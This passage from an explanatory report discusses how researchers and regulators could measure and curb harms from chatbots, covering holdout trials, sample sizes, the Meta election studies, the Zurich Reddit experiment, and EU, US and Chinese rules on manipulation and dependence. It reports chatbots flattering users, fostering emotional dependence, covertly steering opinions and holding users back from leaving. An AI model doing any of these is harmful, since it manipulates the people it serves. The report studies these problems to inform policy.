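DeepMind has released the materials so that others can repeat the tests. In DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The study also provides little evidence about influence that accumulates, because it measures the effect of a single session.

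*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a later DeepMind experiment in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had neither. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated conversations than on personalisation. However, every group talked to a chatbot, so the experiment had no comparison group for the repeated conversations. Relationship advice is close to the opening case, but five days is much shorter than several months.

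### Withholding a feature from real users

A randomised holdout can last much longer, because it follows people who already use the product. A company could run one like this:

1. Pick a feature that might cause harm, such as memory or a warmer voice.
2. Invite users to join, and ask them how lonely they are, how often they see friends and how sure they are of certain beliefs.
3. Randomly withhold the feature from half of them.
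4. Repeat the questions after three, six and twelve months, and perhaps ask people to do a familiar task without AI.
5. Compare everyone who was offered the feature with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it.

The last step keeps the two groups alike, since people who choose to use a feature differ from those who ignore it. But it also dilutes the effect. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that offered randomly chosen patients a healthcare chatbot, which only 17 per cent of them used. The effects on those who used it were roughly five times the average across everyone offered it.

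Holdouts work better for single features than for whole chatbots. Someone who loses access to ChatGPT for a year can easily switch to Claude or Gemini, and the experiment would then compare one chatbot with another.

### What happened when Meta tried it

The closest precedent is a set of experiments that Meta and outside academics ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues recruited 23,377 users through invitations at the top of their Facebook feeds. For three months, the treatment group saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics (36.2 per cent of what they saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group). In surveys after the election, the change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including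 hostility towards the other party.

"No measurable effect" means the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. They could easily have missed an effect as small as that of eight weeks of covert steering (0.034 SD). The experiment changed participants' own feeds but not their friends' feeds, so it could not show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed. According to an analysis published by Tech Policy Press, surveys of stable attitudes generally do not respond to short-term product changes.

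*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) replaced Facebook's usual ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. People with the newest-first feed saw more untrustworthy content, so the usual algorithm seemed to protect users. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the control group was not using Facebook's normal feed.

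The original study found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first one. From other Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24 per cent around the time of the emergency changes. If that drop applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown only about 22 per cent less than the newest-first feed:

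1 − (0.591 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 0.22

This is a rough correction, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently. The same problem could easily affect a chatbot trial, since companies often update their models and system prompts. Researchers would need a dated log of every change to both versions, or a promise that neither will change. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows it is under study could change its algorithm to improve its image.

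### How many people a trial needs

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2 ÷ n), in SDs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent level, a trial needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8 (the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the two figures used earlier for the slanted model). Rearranging gives:

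people per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

| Effect (SD) | A result of about this size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | One open conversation about basic income | 121 |
| 0.20 | Worse results on fractions after practice with AI | 390 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert steering | 13,600 |
| 0.004 | None of the experiments described so far | 980,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people, so a trial must be much larger when few people use the feature being tested. Suppose a feature changes its users by 0.2 SD but only 17 per cent of people use it, as with the healthcare chatbot. The average effect is then 0.034 SD, and the trial needs 13,600 people per group instead of the 390 it would need if everyone used the feature.

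Asking people the same questions before the trial reduces the number. If r is the correlation between their answers before and after, then:

people per group ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ effect²

With a correlation of 0.9, a trial could detect an effect of 0.034 SD with about 2,600 people per group. Velez and colleagues used this method in their study of covert steering. Without adjustment, their 2,566 final respondents would have given a standard error of roughly 0.04. Adjusting for six earlier measurements of people's views on basic income and some other background data reduced it to 0.018, the same reduction they would have got by recruiting four or five times as many people.

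Even so, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or larger (2.8 × 0.018). If the true effect was 0.034 SD, the researchers had about a 60 per cent chance of finding it with the one-sided test they had registered, so an identical study could easily miss it.

Only large companies could run the biggest trials. A trial with two groups of a million people each could detect an effect of 0.004 SD, and those two million people would be less than 0.2 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. But all two million would have to answer the survey, so the company would need to invite 20 million people if one in ten responded.

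Official records can sometimes replace surveys. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, 6 million of whom the researchers matched to voting records. A message encouraging people to vote led about 60,000 more of its recipients to do so, or roughly one in a thousand. About 280,000 more people voted because their friends had received the message. Researchers who measured only the effect on recipients would have missed most of the additional votes.

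At this scale, chance is no longer the main source of error. Suppose a feature drives away an extra 1 per cent of users, whose wellbeing is 0.4 SD lower than everyone else's. Their departure alone would raise the average wellbeing of the remaining users by 0.004 SD, and the feature would seem to have helped.

### Platforms that researchers control

Researchers can avoid relying on a company by building their own chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did. They then control the instructions, keep every message and know when anything changes. But finding users is hard. The team sent about 1,600 invitations for every person who ended up in the experiment.

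Shared software makes it easier to build the chatbot for an experiment, but not to recruit participants. *Cloze* (Flathers, Cipriani and Torous, 2026) describes a free platform for mental health research, built because commercial chatbots give researchers little experimental control. The platform lets a team choose the model, its instructions and the schedule of conversations, and apply the same safety limits to every model. *Deliberate Lab* (2025) describes the platform that DeepMind used to study manipulation. In one year, researchers created 597 experiments on it, with 9,195 participant entries. The average was only about 15 entries per experiment, partly because many experiments were trial runs.

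Researchers can also alter a commercial product from the outside. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked people to install a browser extension that rearranged their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. Over six months, in a sample of 9,386 people, five alternative ranking methods reduced hostility between supporters of the two main US parties by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. This included a fall of 1.5 degrees, on a 100-degree scale, in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the fall reversed the equivalent of two and a half years of growth.

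A similar extension could remove flattery from a chatbot's replies before the user sees them, while letting people keep their usual accounts and histories. However, it would not work in phone apps, which Stray and colleagues could not alter either. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey.

### Who could run the trials

A company that runs its own trial can choose flattering measures, such as user satisfaction, and withhold bad results. Meta's agreement with the academics partly addressed these problems. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, received no payment, and registered their plan before the data became available. Meta could not block publication. But the academics worked inside a system that Meta controlled, and the published study of the newest-first feed did not report the 63 emergency changes.

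Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved outside researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. These services have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, 2025). Researchers have been able to request previously unavailable data since 29 October 2025 (ERA Portal Austria, *Delegated act on data access enters into force*, 2025).

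The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until the end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

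This leaves out much of what matters for harm that accumulates. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. Researchers might therefore get data on how ChatGPT presents election news, but not on what it tells people about their friends over several months. The boundary will probably be hard to draw, because ChatGPT often searches during conversations.

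Access to data under Article 40 also does not include a right to run experiments, so researchers cannot make OpenAI withhold a feature from anyone. They could, however, ask for the results of A/B tests the company has already run, which would at least come from randomly chosen groups.

### Consent and the Reddit experiment

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its users. Over several months, the researchers had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments. They posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, they first used a language model to guess the target's age, gender and politics from the target's past posts.

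Nobody in these discussions had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish, so the experiment added little to scientific knowledge even though the forum's users had borne its risks.

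The researchers' main defence was that people would have behaved differently if they had known. This is a real difficulty, but researchers can get consent without revealing everything. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but not what the assistant would argue for. They also set up instant alerts so that staff could respond to dangerous conversations.

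DeepMind also deceived people in its manipulation study, inventing charities, investment funds and supplements, but its participants had signed up for research and had to pass a quiz on the explanation they received afterwards. In the five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues told every participant, including those who dropped out, which version they had used, and offered to delete their data. The team had noticed in a pilot that the model was escalating the emotional content of conversations, and changed the model's instructions before the main trial.

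Testing a reduction in possible harm is also safer than testing an increase. For this reason, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the number of like-minded posts people saw instead of increasing it. A chatbot company could compare its current model with a less flattering one, so that nobody received more flattery than usual.

Companies already test new versions on users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Measuring wellbeing as well as approval should not make such a trial more objectionable, provided that people agree to answer the surveys.

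### Harms too rare or too slow for a trial

Delusions and suicides are too rare for most trials. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sample size is approximately:

people per group = 7.84 × (rate in group A + rate in group B) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

Suppose again that 2 in 10,000 people a year develop psychosis without a chatbot. To detect a feature that doubled that rate, a year-long trial would need about 118,000 people per group. To detect one that raised it by 10%, the trial would need about 8.2 million per group. Yet a 10% rise among 1.2 billion users would mean 24,000 extra cases a year. Surveys would also miss many cases, because people in a psychotic episode may not answer. And researchers could not ethically continue a trial once they had good evidence that a feature was causing psychosis.

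For harms like these, researchers have to start from known cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports, some of them second-hand. Researchers can use such reports to decide which behaviour to look for, but not to estimate how often the harms occur. A better next step would be to compare people with a new diagnosis to similar people who stayed well, looking at how each group had used chatbots earlier. This would be weaker evidence than a trial, because early symptoms can lead people to use chatbots more.

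Slow harms are hard to study by experiment because participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached only 439 of them, or 37 per cent, about a year later. At that rate, a trial would have to start with about 36,700 people per group to end with 13,600. Those who stay may also differ from those who leave, and statistical corrections for this depend on assumptions about the missing people.

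A ten-year trial would be harder still. It might test whether children who grow up with AI companions form fewer friendships, or whether doctors who train with AI ever learn to manage without it. But companies replace their models within months, so the results would describe a product that no longer existed. Few people would go without AI for ten years, and those who did would still have friends, teachers and colleagues who used it.

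When a change affects a whole society, such as institutions gradually ceasing to serve people, there is no unaffected group for comparison. A company could launch a feature in randomly chosen countries first, which would capture some of the effects that spread between people. But there are fewer than 200 countries, and elections and recessions would affect their citizens' attitudes far more than a feature that made a chatbot slightly warmer.

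## Laws and company commitments on manipulation and dependence

Regulators and courts, like researchers, cannot observe what a person would have done without the chatbot. Some laws nevertheless require proof that a chatbot changed someone's decision or injured them. Others regulate how companies design and run chatbots, so a company can violate these laws even if nobody can show that the chatbot affected a user.

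### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation by any AI system, whether the user is an adult or a child. The ban has applied since February 2025 and penalties since 2 August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out what a regulator has to establish, which comes down to three elements:

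1. *Technique.* The system uses subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques.
2. *Material distortion.* The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour, by appreciably weakening people's ability to make an informed decision. They then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
3. *Significant harm.* The decision is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to someone else.

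Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even if no human intended to deceive anyone, so it could cover a model that learned manipulative tactics from users' ratings. It is less clear whether agreeing with people counts as a manipulative technique. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines' examples of systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm include companions designed to make users more engaged, provided they do not manipulate or deceive. A complaint about the assistant in the opening case would probably fail at the first element, the use of a manipulative technique, because the assistant mostly did what the user asked.

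The second element looks impossible to prove for one person, but the Act also covers effects on groups. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that changes to the Commission's original proposal extended the ban from individuals to groups and from intended effects to unintended ones. A randomised experiment can show what a group would otherwise have done. In the study of e-book shoppers, for example, the chatbot's promotion more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. A regulator could argue that this is material distortion without identifying which shoppers the chatbot had swayed.

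That case would then fail because the harm has to be significant, and someone who buys the wrong novel loses little. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation) mentions harms that accumulate over time, in connection with a neighbouring ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. So many small harms to one vulnerable person might count together. It is an open question whether tiny harms to millions of people amount to significant harm to a group.

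The harm requirement also allows manipulation for good ends, such as the guidelines' example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, applies to developers that sign it and whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These developers must assess several risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The code specifically mentions conversations of several turns and people who cannot detect the influence.

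The developer estimates the risk and judges whether it is acceptable by criteria it has set itself, and nobody has to prove that a particular user changed. This suits diffuse influence better than Article 5 does, at least when someone is planning the influence. Sycophancy is harder to classify as "strategic" because it pushes each user in the direction they already lean.

### California and New York

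California's SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots, has been in force since January 2026. *CA SB243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, so it may cover a general assistant that people also confide in.

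The law does little for adults. Companies must tell them they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report anything about dependence.

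On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for children, SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The full text is in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026). From 1 July 2027, companies that let under-18s use a companion chatbot must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed version. By default, they must also turn off push notifications, turn off memory of earlier conversations (with an exception for some older teenagers), and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

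Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child come back often
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions.

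Of the American laws described here, this one comes closest to addressing the diffuse harms in the opening case, although that case involved an adult. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The prosecutor has to show that the company broke a rule, such as by failing to take reasonable measures against flattery, but not that the flattery changed anyone.

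Families who sue have a harder task. They must show that the child suffered actual harm as a result of the violation, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Civil courts usually ask whether the violation more likely than not caused the harm. When the same harm also happens to people who never use a chatbot, statistics give a rough answer:

share of cases the feature caused = (rate with the feature − rate without it) ÷ rate with the feature

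Assuming a feature prevents no cases, it causes more than half of the cases among its users only if it more than doubles the rate. A feature that raised the rate of psychosis by 10 per cent would have caused 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 per cent, of the cases among its users. A family relying only on statistics would probably lose, even if the feature caused thousands of extra cases a year. A transcript in which the chatbot urged a particular dangerous act would help a family much more than evidence that it had agreed with the user for months.

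SB 1119 may also produce better evidence. Larger companies must have an independent audit by January 2029 and normally every two years after that. The auditor's report must document tests of whether the protective measures worked. The full report stays confidential, but the company must publish a summary.

It appears that neither law would require break reminders for children in the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes the earlier duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, and does not delay the deletion. Most California laws take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, but the new time limits start on 1 July.

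New York's law covers users of all ages and has been in force since 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law excludes systems used mainly for research, technical assistance or efficiency, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* adds that the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations but that users cannot sue.

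A missing notice is easy to prove because the evidence is in a single conversation. But an operator that shows every notice on time complies with this rule no matter how much it flatters its users or discourages them from leaving.

### China's rules on dependence

China has gone furthest in banning dependence itself. At the end of December 2025, it released draft rules aimed at addiction and other psychological harms from AI companions (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The final version took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

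*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, goes through the rules article by article. The rules apply to services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency or damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to get users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. As written, the rules cover most of the opening case, including the flattery, the reliance and the lost friend. However, they exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, so an assistant that began by helping to word a message might fall outside them.

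Some of the duties are easier to check. For example, when a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold the user back by continuing the interaction. A regulator could find a violation in a single message, such as the companion Jessie's "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

Other duties require a provider to look for patterns over time. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display reminders that the content comes from an AI, and a further reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If it detects an intention to commit suicide or the risk of a major loss of property, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The assessment must cover how long people use the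 service, so regulators could see signs of dependence that don't appear in any single conversation.

The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), roughly what New York can fine a company for two days of violations. The authorities can also order a company to suspend new registrations or the service itself, which a large provider would fear much more than a fine.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

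The US has no federal equivalent of these rules, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about companion chatbots and children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

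A separate FTC investigation, which began in summer 2026, could lead to enforcement. CBS News reported the investigation on 30 September (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*) and the subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so the investigation may have little to do with influence that builds up through conversation.

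The FTC could still address such influence in two ways. It can act against deceptive practices, which mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices, without having to show that anyone's beliefs changed as a result. If adverts secretly affected ChatGPT's answers, for example, OpenAI's promise that they do not would be deceptive. The agency can also demand internal documents, including A/B test results, which outside researchers rarely see.

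The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the standard can cover diffuse harm. But it also said that emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. An assistant that steered millions of people into paying slightly too much for insurance would therefore be easier to challenge as unfair than one that made them slightly lonelier.

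### What the companies have promised

Leading developers also publish frameworks that list which model abilities would require extra safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks, but the April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

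Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Influence that builds up slowly, and that a second conversation can sometimes undo, does not meet those criteria. They are a reasonable definition of catastrophe, but under them no level of persuasive ability would by itself hold back a release. OpenAI later promised to treat sycophancy as grounds for stopping a release, which fills part of the gap.

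Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It said the addition built on its research into how models manipulate people. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a result. DeepMind's experiments on volunteers are one way to test whether a model reaches that threshold.

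Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions published in 2025, set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion. Under the company's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, the model should not manipulate people and should encourage reliance only where the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard is close to the definition of harmful reliance used here, and it covers adults and everyday advice, which most of the laws do not. But it depends on the model correctly predicting what a person would endorse, and outsiders cannot easily check how often it does so.

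A threshold for persuasive skill would also have missed the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because a model needs no unusual skill to agree with people too readily.

### Do labels, reminders and time limits work?

Many of these rules rely on telling people that they are dealing with an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), tested this kind of disclosure on more than 1,500 Americans, who read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some saw a label saying that an AI wrote the text, some saw a label saying that a human expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

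This is not surprising, since an argument about drug imports is no weaker when a machine writes it. Chatbot users also already know they are talking to a machine. Even a label saying who paid for a recommendation, which should be more useful, had little effect on what people chose in the e-book experiment.

The rules on time differ in whom they cover and when they apply:

| Rule | Who is covered | What happens | When |
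|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users of AI companions | Notice that the user is not talking to a human | At the start, then every 3 hours |
| California, SB 243 | Users known to be minors | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI | Every 3 hours |
| China | Users who show signs of dependence | Reminder of time spent | Every 2 hours |
| California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Under-18s, unless a parent changes the setting | Use stops | After 1 hour per session or 2 hours a day |

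Most of the dependence researchers have measured arose far below these limits. Participants in the month-long trials of ChatGPT and of relationship-seeking models averaged at most ten minutes of use a day.

Reminders would reach the small number of people who chat for hours, including some of those who become delusional. The evidence that reminders would help them is indirect and not encouraging. Many people who kept seeking reassurance from Claude continued after it pointed out the habit, and Eugene Torres's own suspicions of his chatbot did not protect him. A notice that nobody is there might even be painful for a lonely person. Reminders are easy to add and may be useful to someone who has only lost track of time, but they are a weak remedy for dependence.

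A limit that ends the session is stronger if people cannot get around it, but China's experience with video games suggests that they often can. In 2019, China restricted how long minors could play online. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. The data did not show players' ages, so a fall among children alone could have gone unnoticed. California's daily limit has a loophole because it applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager who used three companies' products could chat for six hours a day.

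The rules about what a chatbot may say have more evidence behind them. SB 1119 restricts several of the ways a model can act like a friend, and friend-like behavior increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Switching off memory is a weaker measure, since memory made little difference in the same trial. Memory may still matter over longer periods, or for a user whose false beliefs a chatbot keeps bringing up.

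### Free speech and useful advice

A law broad enough to cover every chatbot that gradually changes someone's mind would also cover one that talks a believer out of a conspiracy theory. If companies are liable for harmful influence but gain nothing from helpful influence, they have reason to make their chatbots evasive, and people would lose frank advice about a bad contract or a worrying symptom.

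Children could also lose useful tools. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues that many copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Age checks also affect adults. Under SB 1119, a company must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

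Governments may also abuse a power to decide which influence is harmful. The article of China's rules that bans inducing dependence also bans spreading rumours and violating "socialist core values". According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the US FTC asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots' answers. To enforce a rule against bias, officials have to decide what an unbiased answer would be. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on adverts for sugary food during children's television, according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). *The Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

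Supporters of regulation can reply that a law can restrict a company's methods without restricting opinions. Under such a law, a chatbot could still argue for or against a higher minimum wage, but it could not claim to be conscious, hide a sponsor or try to stop a user from leaving. Consumer law has long banned sellers from lying without preventing anyone from recommending a product. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected.

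This reply is convincing for deception and for making it hard for users to leave, where an official can identify the offending message without judging the user's opinions or way of life. It is less convincing for flattery and emotional support, where the rule depends on how much is too much. SB 1119 explicitly allows a chatbot to give a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But a teenager with a violent parent may need to talk for a while before asking for that information, and a company worried about encouraging reliance could end the conversation too soon.
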